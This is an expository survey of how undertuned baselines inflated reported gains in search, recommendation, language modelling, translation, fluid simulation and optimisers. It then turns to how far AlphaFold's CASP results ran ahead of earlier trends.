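If two techniques exploit the same information, their individual gains can be real but not add together. For example, one technique might find related words in a thesaurus and another in the top search results. Each would help a plain keyword system, but the second might add little once the first was in place.

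*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) tested this by applying six methods for making search results more varied to 71 existing systems. A significant gain over a weak system poorly predicted a similar gain over a strong one, and some methods made strong systems worse. Testing against several weak systems did not solve the problem.

Kharazmi and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2009 plots, which mixed short queries with longer ones that included the topic's description. The best TREC scores usually came from longer queries. When they compared only short queries, some papers beat the best TREC score, and on two collections most did. Terrier's 0.248 also came from longer queries, so its lead over the published results may be partly unfair. The evidence that weak baselines were widespread is therefore stronger than the evidence that search made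 no progress.

### Lin's two examples

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, argued that the "neural hype" had made the problem of weak baselines worse. He compared the results of two recent neural papers, which he left anonymous, with those of his own keyword systems on Robust04, a 2004 TREC collection of about 500,000 news articles and 250 topics.

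| AP on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's best keyword baseline | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Paper's best neural system | 0.297 | 0.272 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.297 | 0.299 |

The neural gain disappeared in the first paper, and in the second the neural model scored below the tuned baseline. Lin had tried 760 combinations of the two BM25 settings and up to 27,500 combinations of the RM3 settings. He chose the settings on some topics and scored them on others, so he did not simply fit them to the test.

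Tuning alone did not remove the gain in the second paper, where the neural system still led tuned BM25 by 0.019. Adding query expansion, which the paper had left out of its comparison, put the baseline ahead. The baseline's main weakness was the lack of this technique, which had been available for 14 years.

Lin chose the two examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it was. The second paper's main experiments also used a different collection. Lin was discussing search with few labelled examples, but he accepted that companies with huge logs of users' queries and clicks could probably get large gains from neural networks. He thought the most likely cause of the weak baselines was bias in how much effort researchers put into tuning, because a stronger baseline makes a new method look less impressive.

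### 109 papers on one collection

Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, checked his claim systematically in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They searched 11 conferences and journals for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04, and added a few from other sources. Of the 130 papers they examined, 109 gave usable AP scores, and 18 of those proposed neural methods. They recorded each paper's baseline and best result.

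| Result | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 TREC entry (0.258) | 36 | 8 |
| Best result below that median | 25 | 4 |
| Best result below untuned BM25 with RM3 | 65 | 12 |
| Best result below tuned BM25 with RM3 (0.303) | 86 | 16 |

Scores showed no obvious upward trend over the 14 years. Only six papers beat 0.333, the best score in the original evaluation. The highest score, 0.3686, came in 2009 from a non-neural method that combined several systems' rankings.

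Some of the 109 papers were meant to make search faster or propose a new framework, so a low score was not always a failure. But that can't explain why a third of the papers used a baseline below the 2004 median, because a researcher also needs a strong baseline to show that a faster system loses no accuracy.

### Five neural rankers on a strong baseline

A weak baseline doesn't prove that a new method is useless, because the method might still improve a strong system. Yang and colleagues therefore added five neural rankers to their tuned keyword search. Each network rescored the articles that the keyword system had found, and the final score mixed the two:

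final score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × keyword score

They chose α on separate topics, so the system could learn to ignore either component. They ran the experiment twice, dividing the topics first into two groups and then into five, to match the two papers that Lin had criticised.

| AP on Robust04 | Two groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.2987 | 0.3033 |
| With DSSM | 0.2993 | 0.3026 |
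| With CDSSM | 0.2988 | 0.2995 |
| With KNRM | 0.3033 | 0.3036 |
| With DUET | 0.3021 | 0.3051 |
| With DRMM | 0.3126 | 0.3152 |

Only DRMM improved significantly on the baseline. For each query word, it counts how many words in the article are very similar to it, fairly similar, and so on, then learns how to turn those counts into a score. It also uses how rare each word is, so it stays close to keyword matching.

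DRMM's gain over the strong baseline was 0.012 with five groups of topics. The paper that introduced DRMM reported a gain of 0.024 over plain BM25, from 0.255 to 0.279. So about half of the original gain remained, and the other half probably overlapped with the gain from query expansion.

The other four networks may have lacked training data. All five trained only on Robust04's own judgements, and DSSM, CDSSM and KNRM depend mainly on learning which words have similar meanings. Poor settings could also have hurt their results, as happened with the neural translators that Koehn and Knowles trained on small datasets. Yang and colleagues used only one toolkit's versions of the networks and acknowledged that other versions might do better. But *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) cites a later study that reached the same result with more networks and entirely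 different software.

### BERT on a benchmark with more labels

Google released BERT in October 2018. Google had first trained it on a large amount of ordinary text, so others could adapt it to a task with relatively few labelled examples. In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, applied it to search in two stages:

1. BM25 finds 1,000 passages that might answer the query.
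2. BERT takes the query and one passage together as input and estimates the probability, s, that the passage is relevant. The system sorts the passages by this probability.

During training, a relevant passage adds −log(s) to the total error and an irrelevant one adds −log(1 − s), so the network learns to give high probabilities only to relevant passages. BERT takes the query and passage together as one input, so it can use word order and context as well as matching words.

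They tested it on MS MARCO, a benchmark with about a million real queries from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. The benchmark's measure, MRR@10, is the average of these scores, and the table gives it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System on MS MARCO | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25, untuned | 16.5 |
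| KNRM | 19.8 |
| Conv-KNRM | 27.1 |
| IRNet, previous best entry | 28.1 |
| BERT | 35.8 |

BERT more than doubled BM25's score, but that BM25 system was untuned and had no query expansion. IRNet is the fairer comparison, and BERT beat it by 7.7 points, or 27%. On the leaderboard, IRNet's entry is dated 2 January 2019 and BERT's is dated 7 January. At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks. According to *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019), every later entry up to October used BERT in some form.

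Moving from Robust04's 250 topics to a million queries probably helped all the neural systems. KNRM, which had added almost nothing on Robust04, beat BM25 by 3.3 points here, although against a weaker baseline. But Conv-KNRM, an extension of KNRM, scored 8.7 points below BERT with the same labels available, so the extra labels can't explain BERT's lead over the older networks. BERT was also already 1.4 points ahead of IRNet after training on only 100,000 pairs of queries and passages, less than half of those available.

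### BERT on Robust04

Robust04 was a harder test of whether BERT's gain was real, because many neural systems had already failed to beat its tuned keyword baseline. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, March 2019) improved on that baseline by 8%, from 0.3033 to 0.3278. The articles were often too long for BERT, so it scored each sentence separately. The system then combined the highest few sentence scores with the keyword score.

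Later that year the same laboratory reached 0.3697, which was 27% above an untuned BM25 and RM3 system and 22% above the tuned one. In *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on MS MARCO's web passages, on judgements about tweets, or on both, but not on news articles, and then tested it on three news collections.

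| AP | Robust04 | Core17 | Core18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.290 | 0.282 | 0.314 |
| With BERT trained on web passages | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| With BERT trained on tweets | 0.344 | 0.315 | 0.342 |
| With BERT trained on web passages, then tweets | 0.370 | 0.332 | 0.352 |

BERT's success on MS MARCO's web passages did not carry over to news. When trained only on those passages, it made almost no difference on two of the news collections and only matched the tuned keyword system on Robust04. Keyword search therefore remained competitive when the new documents were unlike the training data. Training on tweets helped far more, even though tweets look even less like newspaper articles. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz and colleagues had expected the web passages to transfer better, but a good score on MS MARCO was an unreliable guide to which system would work best on other collections.

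The tweet data had only about 225 queries, fewer than Robust04, so a large set of search labels was helpful but not essential. Most of BERT's advantage over earlier networks probably came from its initial training on ordinary text.

BERT's gain survived a strong baseline partly because BERT used information that keyword search could not. *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) reports that on Robust04 BERT beat competing methods by about 10% when the query was the topic's title, and by about 20% when it was the full-sentence description. The extra words in a sentence can worsen a keyword system's results, but BERT can use them to infer what the searcher wants.

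Lin withdrew his scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), an article for the December 2019 issue of the journal that had published his original criticism. He had been wrong to doubt that neural networks could soon make real gains with few search labels. His objection to the 2018 comparisons still stands, because BERT's success doesn't make the older networks any better.

### Plotting absolute scores over time

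The plots by Armstrong's and Yang's groups suggest a check that works in any field with a stable benchmark, including recommendation, language modelling and simulation, where weak baselines have also been a problem. The check is to plot every baseline and every new result by year on the same test set, with a horizontal line for a well-tuned standard system, instead of collecting each paper's claimed gain. The main points of such a plot for Robust04 are below.

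| Date | System | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Best TREC entry | 0.333 |
| 2009 | Combined non-neural systems | 0.3686 |
| 2018 | Best published neural system | 0.312 |
| March 2019 | First BERT system | 0.328 |
| November 2019 | BERT trained on web passages and tweets | 0.3697 |

The record rose by about 0.007 a year between 2004 and 2009. BERT beat the 2009 record by 0.0011 ten years later, a gain equal to about two months of progress at that earlier rate. By AI Impacts' formula, BERT was nearly ten years behind the earlier trend. On MS MARCO, the same approach beat the previous best by 27% within a week, but that benchmark had no long history of results to show whether the gain was unusual.

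The best neural score on Robust04, however, rose by 0.057 in about a year. BERT only matched an older record set by combining several systems, but its design was much simpler. The same was true of the first deep network for Switchboard. The plot should therefore include results below the record. It should also use the same kind of query throughout, because a change from titles to full descriptions could look like progress.

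## Undertuned baselines in recommendation, language modelling and simulation

Weak baselines were also common outside document search. From 2017, researchers used better-tuned baselines to repeat published comparisons in several other fields, and most of the gains they checked shrank or disappeared. In language modelling and translation, older neural networks matched newer ones, so these results are not evidence for engineered methods. In recommendation and fluid simulation, simple or engineered methods often beat the neural networks.

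### How a method can beat itself

Before training a network, people choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Suppose a method's ten plausible settings give accuracies of 78.4, 78.9, 79.3, 79.6, 79.9, 80.1, 80.4, 80.7, 81.0 and 81.7%. A researcher gives the method a new name, tries all ten settings and reports 81.7%. For the baseline, the researcher runs the same method once under its old name, with a random setting.

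The baseline scores 80.0% on average, so the "new" method appears to gain 1.7 points, and it wins nine times out of ten. If the baseline gets two random tries, the average gap falls to 1.1 points, and with five tries it falls to about half a point. Rerunning both systems with the published settings would reproduce the original gap, so repeating the experiment doesn't expose the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts a baseline as strong only if it was tuned with at least as much care and computing power as the new method.

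Researchers can also weaken a baseline by copying its score from earlier work. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compared stored accuracies for image networks with those of freshly trained copies. For four selected networks, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low on average, and an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. The stored accuracies were furthest off where the apparent gain was largest, as expected, since an unusually low baseline is easy to beat.

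*When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) retracts a gain reported in its first version, which had compared the new method with an estimated baseline score. The baseline repaired a search index on a fixed schedule. The first version tested it with no repairs and with four or more, then estimated its score with one repair by linear interpolation. By that estimate, the first repair gave 25% of the possible improvement, but a real run showed 50.6%. Against a baseline that had been run, the new method's estimated gains were all slightly negative.

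### Neural recommenders and nearest neighbours

A recommender picks a short list of items, such as films, for each user based on what people have already chosen. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 neural methods for this task in the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. They could reproduce only seven, because their criteria required working code and at least one of the original datasets. They ran the neural methods with the published settings and gave each simple method 35 tuning runs.

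One of the simple methods, nearest neighbours, recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen. If the data only record whether someone chose an item, the similarity of two items is:

similarity = users who chose both ÷ (√(users of first × users of second) + h)

The setting h lowers the similarity of items with few users. Suppose two popular films have 100 viewers each, 50 of whom watched both, and two obscure films have only one viewer, who watched both. If h is zero, the popular pair has a similarity of 0.5 and the obscure pair has a similarity of 1. If h is 10, the similarities are 0.45 and 0.09. The paper that introduced CMN, one of the seven neural methods, used nearest neighbours as a baseline but left out h.

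The next table gives one result for each neural method. All the measures are based on whether a system lists items that the user chose, and higher is better.

| Neural method | Dataset | Neural score | Best non-neural score | Non-neural method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Epinions | 0.420 | 0.543 | most popular items |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100k | 0.308 | 0.333 | nearest neighbours |
| CVAE | CiteULike | 0.077 | 0.184 | nearest neighbours with item descriptions |
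| CDL | CiteULike | 0.054 | 0.214 | nearest neighbours on item descriptions only |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M | 0.549 | 0.559 | linear model |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M | 0.184 | 0.291 | random walk between users and items |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix | 0.263 | 0.255 | linear model |

On the Epinions data, CMN lost to a method that gave every user the same list of the most popular items. It lost by much less on other datasets. CVAE and CDL beat the simple methods on some datasets when the lists were at least 100 items long, though few users would read that far.

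Some of the original gains came from how the test data was chosen or used. The code for MCRec and NeuMF used test scores to decide which stage of training to report. SpectralCF beat the best simple method by 50% on the MovieLens test set that its developers published, but popular items made up a far larger share of that set than they would in a random sample. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues divided the data at random, SpectralCF scored slightly below a method that recommends the most popular items to everyone.

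Later papers also reused weak baselines. Several used NeuMF, so a new network that beat it could be presented as an advance even though a tuned linear model had already beaten it.

An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders. This is strong evidence against those methods on those datasets, but weaker evidence against neural recommenders in general, because many of the datasets had only a few hundred thousand ratings, compared with 100 million in the Netflix Prize data released a decade earlier. The linear model also learns its weights from data, so its wins are not evidence for hand-engineering.

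### Newer networks and older ones

The usual score for language models is perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely words. By 2017, two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, had overtaken the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. An automated search through thousands of designs had produced NAS.

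Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three designs with the same automatic program, which needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The networks in this table have 24 to 28 million weights.

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
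| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues thought the LSTM gained more than the highway network because the highway network's developers had already tuned their own design more thoroughly.

Copied settings can also make a model perform much worse. On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, an LSTM with the settings chosen for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, and retuning it for the new data lowered this to 65.9. This improvement of 10.4 was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs on the same data. On a third dataset, however, the highway network's original score remained slightly better than any in the audit, whose networks trained for only about a tenth as long.

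*Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Neubig, 2017) tested four published techniques for improving translation on both a basic neural system and a stronger one. The stronger system used subwords, a better training schedule and three averaged networks, which together raised its BLEU score by four to five points. The table shows how much each technique then added.

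| Technique | English–French, basic | English–French, strong | Czech–English, basic | Czech–English, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Dictionary scores | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Phrase-based translation as a hint | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Extra phrase pairs in training | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

(The basic system for the third technique already used subwords.)

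Only the extra phrase pairs helped both strong systems, and a gain of 0.1 could easily be luck. But not all the gains came from weak baselines, since dropout and the extra pairs helped the strong Czech system at least as much as the basic one. The dictionary scores and phrase-based hints taken from the engineered system had mainly helped with rare words, which the stronger networks could handle better on their own.

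### Learned solvers for fluid equations

Fluid simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure vary over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and advances in small time steps. In two dimensions, making the grid eight times coarser in each direction and the time steps eight times longer gives a less accurate answer but reduces the work by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, assuming the work is proportional to the number of grid cells times the number of steps.

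Researchers often train a network on the output of a slow, accurate solver, then report how much faster the network is than that solver. This comparison is unfair if the network is less accurate, because the solver can also trade accuracy for speed. The standard solver runs 512 times faster on the coarse grid than on the fine one.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison between a learned solver and a standard one. The comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for that equation. They searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of learned and standard solvers on fluid-related equations. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat the standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. The 14 that they judged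 fair tended to report smaller gains.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the learned solver lost in seven. The second most cited article had reported a 24-fold speed-up, but its network was ten times slower than a better standard method. In the other three cases, the learned solver kept a smaller advantage. Two reported speed-ups of 1,000-fold, including one from the most cited article, fell to sevenfold.

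These ten articles were mostly highly cited and dealt with fairly simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the seven defeats among them don't provide an estimate for all 76. The review also excluded weather and climate models. However, speed comparisons of this kind favour the learned solvers because they leave out the time needed to produce training data and train the network.

Researchers also seem to leave out unfavourable comparisons, a problem that better baselines can't fix. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method known to be much slower than standard solvers for these problems. Only 8% mentioned relative speed or computation in the abstract, compared with 80% of the articles that claimed to beat standard solvers.

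### Training methods for language models

Recent work on large language models has the same problem. An optimiser is the procedure that updates a network's weights at each training step, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Many papers have claimed that alternatives train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but several of them copied the learning rate for their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that tuning this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

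They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately and calculated:

speed-up = data AdamW needs to reach a given error ÷ data the alternative needs

The highest speed-up was 1.4, on small models. On models with 1.2 billion weights, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree about the larger models. They worked out rules for changing the settings as a model grows. Three alternatives that followed these rules stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but they quickly lost this advantage under the wrong rules.

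Wen and colleagues may therefore have undertuned the newer optimisers at the largest size, much as Koehn and Knowles had undertuned neural translation on small datasets. They predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and the full search they describe as a check on those predictions used AdamW rather than a newer optimiser. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in a model's error can correspond to a 40% change in the computing needed, so small tuning errors matter a lot. The two groups agree that a twofold speed-up was an overestimate, but it is unclear how much of the real gain lasts as models grow.

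Gains have also disappeared in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. A popular method, LoRA, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 studies of versions meant to improve on it and found that 46 had used one fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine of these versions and the original, the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. The best learning rate differed between versions, by a factor of ten in one case, so comparing them at a single rate favoured whichever version it suited.

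### Inflated gains and absent ones

A weak baseline can exaggerate a real gain or make one appear where none exists. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that automatically speed up AI software, one piece of code ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline. Similarly, adapting the older Switchboard system to each speaker reduced the neural network's lead without removing it. The new method for repairing a search index, by contrast, had no measurable advantage left.

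Learned methods may still be the best available even when a particular gain disappears completely. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) found that published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same data differed by up to 13 points, which they trace to settings such as the learning rate. A new method could therefore beat a published BERT score and still be worse than a well-tuned BERT. Many methods that first turn the texts into graphs scored below BERT, and some also scored below logistic regression on word counts. Yet in the review, which now covers methods up to May 2026, they still find that fine-tuned BERT-like networks are usually the best choice when there is enough training data.

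Melis and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language modelling. When deep networks first replaced shallower models, the gains were large enough to show up even in careless comparisons. Later differences between deep networks were much smaller, and tuning could reverse them. The LSTM came out ahead in 2017, but transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, later replaced it as the leading design.

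Neural networks prevailed in language modelling, translation, text classification and, after BERT, document search, even though they had been compared with weak baselines. The audits show no comparable recovery in recommendation or fluid simulation, but they cover only recommendation methods published up to 2018 and simulation methods published up to April 2023.

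## Protein structure prediction: a jump measured against a long record

Researchers who predict protein structures have less freedom to choose a weak baseline than those in recommendation or fluid simulation, because most of them enter the same blind contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). CASP has run every two years since 1994, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 was about 30 years ahead of the trend since the 1990s, but only one to four years ahead of the faster trend that began shortly before DeepMind first entered.

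### The task and the score

A protein is a chain of small molecules called residues, and it folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the residues from a gene, but finding the shape takes slow laboratory work. CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found or are about to find, and publish only their residue sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to predict the shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results, without knowing which team made which prediction. Nobody can tune a system to unpublished answers, so CASP avoids the problem ImageNet had with reused test photographs.

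The main score, GDT (global distance test), lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If 40% of the residues are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the GDT is 70. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' report on the 2018 contest, reports that a random model typically scores 20 to 30. Above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many atomic details are too. Laboratory structures contain errors, so even an excellent prediction is unlikely to reach 100.

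Many proteins have a relative whose structure is already known, and a program can use that structure as a template. The hardest targets have no detectable relative of this kind.

### Fragment assembly and the slow years

For the hardest targets, the older approach was to assemble fragments. A program joined short pieces of chain from known structures, then swapped pieces at random, mostly keeping the changes that lowered an energy score. People designed the score to work for any protein, basing it partly on physics and partly on statistics about known proteins. The program could easily get stuck in a wrong shape because a chain can fold in an enormous number of ways.

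Predictions improved rapidly from a very low level in the early contests, but little in later ones. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the best median score over all targets as 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which it stagnated. Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) describes the curve for the hardest targets as basically flat for about ten years before 2012. AlQuraishi competed in 2018 and was developing his own neural network for the task.

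Progress resumed when researchers learned to extract more information from the evolution of related proteins. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so a program can guess which pairs are in contact by comparing hundreds of related proteins. Simple correlations are misleading, though, because if residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Statistical models that considered all the pairs at once could separate correlations caused by direct contact from indirect ones.

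The table shows the precision of the most confident contact predictions for residues far apart in the chain, and GDT scores on the hardest targets. The 2016 and 2020 GDT scores come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), and the 2018 score comes from Fortune's *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (2020).

| Contest | Contact precision | Best GDT, hardest targets | Main advance |
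|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | about 20% | – | – |
| 2016 | 47% | about 40 | statistical models of all pairs |
| 2018 | 70% | 58 | convolutional networks |
| 2020 | no further gain | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

Contact precision more than doubled in 2016 from its long-standing 20%. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit mainly the better statistics, which some teams combined with machine learning. Progress therefore sped up before deep networks took over. In 2018, networks treated the table of residue pairs as an image, with each pair as a pixel. In *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues call the 2018 improvement another dramatic advance. Several groups achieved it, not just DeepMind.

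The 2020 jump did not appear in contact precision. The organisers suspect that researchers had turned to predicting distances instead.

### From predicted distances to predicted shapes

The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict how far apart each pair of residues was. For each pair, the network gave a probability for every range of distances, and the system turned these into an energy function for that particular protein:

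energy = −Σ log(p(dᵢⱼ) ÷ p₀(dᵢⱼ))

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between residues i and j in a candidate shape, p is the network's probability for that distance, and p₀ is a reference probability that corrects for distances that are common anyway. If p is four times p₀, that pair lowers the energy by log 4. The system added some conventional physics terms and adjusted the whole shape step by step to reduce the total energy.

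DeepMind had also tried assembling fragments, but according to AlQuraishi the team found halfway through the contest that this direct adjustment worked well enough and mostly switched to it. He attributes about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas like this one and half to careful engineering of the network.

In the organisers' report on the 2020 contest, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) list four main changes in AlphaFold 2's design. The network produced the three-dimensional shape itself, used attention (the technique from neural translation) in place of convolutions, had facts about chemical bond geometry built in, and estimated how reliable each part of its answer was. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi adds that it worked directly on the related sequences, while earlier systems summarised them first. Training could also adjust all the stages together to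 improve the final shape.

By 2020 the other leading groups also used deep learning, so AlphaFold 2's lead was over other learned methods. The switch from mostly statistical methods to deep networks came with the 18-point gain of 2018, and the larger 29-point gain came later.

### Thirty years ahead, or one

The targets were similar enough in difficulty that scores can be compared across these contests. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found very small differences in the average difficulty of the hardest targets between 2014 and 2018, and AlQuraishi reports that the 2020 targets were somewhat harder than those of the previous few contests.

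If the best models of the hardest targets in 1994 were no better than random and scored 20, progress to 40 in 2016 averaged 0.9 points a year. This is a generous estimate of the old rate, because a higher starting score would make the rate lower.

AlQuraishi's 2018 article gives two ways to estimate the recent trend. He calculates that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. Given the 18-point gain in the table, that ratio implies an earlier rate of five points a year. He also says that the advance from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's, which implies nine points a year.

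| Earlier trend, hardest targets | Points a year | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2016 | 0.9 | 18 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
| 2012–2016 | 5 | 1.6 years ahead | 3.8 years ahead |
| 2014–2016 | 9 | on trend | 1.2 years ahead |

Measured from the 1990s, both systems pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. If the 1994 models had scored 30 instead of 20, the systems' leads over the earlier trend would be 38 and 62 years. The scores over all targets suggest a similar conclusion. The best median rose by about 13 points between 1994 and 2016, then by 32 points to reach 92.4 in 2020, which put it 51 years ahead of the earlier trend.

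If the trend is measured from 2012 or 2014, neither system comes close to the threshold. The rate of nine points a year is probably too high, because it implies that the best score in 2014 was only 22, hardly better than random. AlQuraishi worked with averages for the top-ranked group, which may not match the scores in the table. If the 2014 score was 30, the rate from 2014 to 2016 was also five points a year, so the middle row of the table is probably the best guide to the recent trend.

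The GDT scale stops at 100, which also limits how large the 2020 jump could be. Even a perfect score would have been only 6.4 years ahead of a trend of five points a year. The gap to 100 shrank by 30% in 2018, from 60 points to 42, and by 69% in 2020, from 42 to 13. Measured by the logarithm of that gap, AlphaFold 2 was 4.6 years ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018, compared with 1.2 years in raw points.

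It makes sense to say that progress sped up in 2016, that AlphaFold went somewhat beyond the new rate, and that AlphaFold 2 added a larger jump in 2020. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two surprising results before changing the trend gives an odd answer here. The rise of 2016 would be the first surprising result and AlphaFold the second, so AlphaFold would count as 18 years ahead of the old trend, and AlphaFold 2 as only a few years ahead of the new one. But much of AlphaFold's apparent lead comes from an acceleration that other groups had started two years earlier.

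### The other teams' scores

Comparing DeepMind with other teams in the same year avoids the need to choose a trend. Fortune reports that DeepMind led the next best team on the hardest targets by about six points in 2018 and 26 in 2020.

| GDT, hardest targets | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | – | 58 | 87 |
| Best other team | about 40 | about 52 | about 61 |

The best score among the other teams rose by 12 points between 2016 and 2018, so about two-thirds of the 18-point gain would have appeared without AlphaFold. It rose another nine points by 2020, for an average of about five points a year over the four years. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's lead equaled five years of progress. The comparison is approximate, partly because Fortune gives an average for 2018 and a median for 2020.

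The other teams' progress also depended partly on DeepMind, whose talks in 2018 had explained enough for many groups to reproduce AlphaFold's results. Without DeepMind, the field might have been further behind in 2020. But some of the important ideas already existed elsewhere. Jinbo Xu's group had independently used a network to predict distances, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a more sophisticated program for turning contacts into a shape. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold, but they were competing and kept their work secret until the contest.

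No such combination came close to matching AlphaFold 2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that another group outscored it on only four of the 96 targets in 2020. About two-thirds of the best models were competitive in accuracy with laboratory structures.

### Data, people and computers

The data don't explain much of DeepMind's lead, because other teams could train on the same public archive of known structures. Sequence databases grew, which helped every method that used related proteins, but the organisers' report on 2018 found that adding large collections of sequences from environmental samples had generally brought only modest gains.

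DeepMind had more computing power than a typical academic group. AlQuraishi says AlphaFold 2 was trained on roughly 128 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for several weeks. Predicting each protein's structure took 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours or days, which he considered a surprisingly large amount of computing. None of the other teams reran their methods with the same resources, so nobody knows how far extra computing alone would have raised their scores.

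Team size is a weaker explanation. DeepMind's 2018 team had about ten researchers, when dozens of academic groups were working on the problem. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but these were divided among many competing groups. AlQuraishi also emphasises DeepMind's organisation, along with the skill of its researchers. They worked full time towards one goal, while academic groups had to train students and publish separately.

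### What experts had expected

At the end of 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that the average score could reach about 85 in four years if the AlphaFold-adjusted trend continued, though he saw no real reason to assume that it would. He recalled in 2020 that he had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years rather than the ten he had expected. Even after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he had guessed a median score of around 80.

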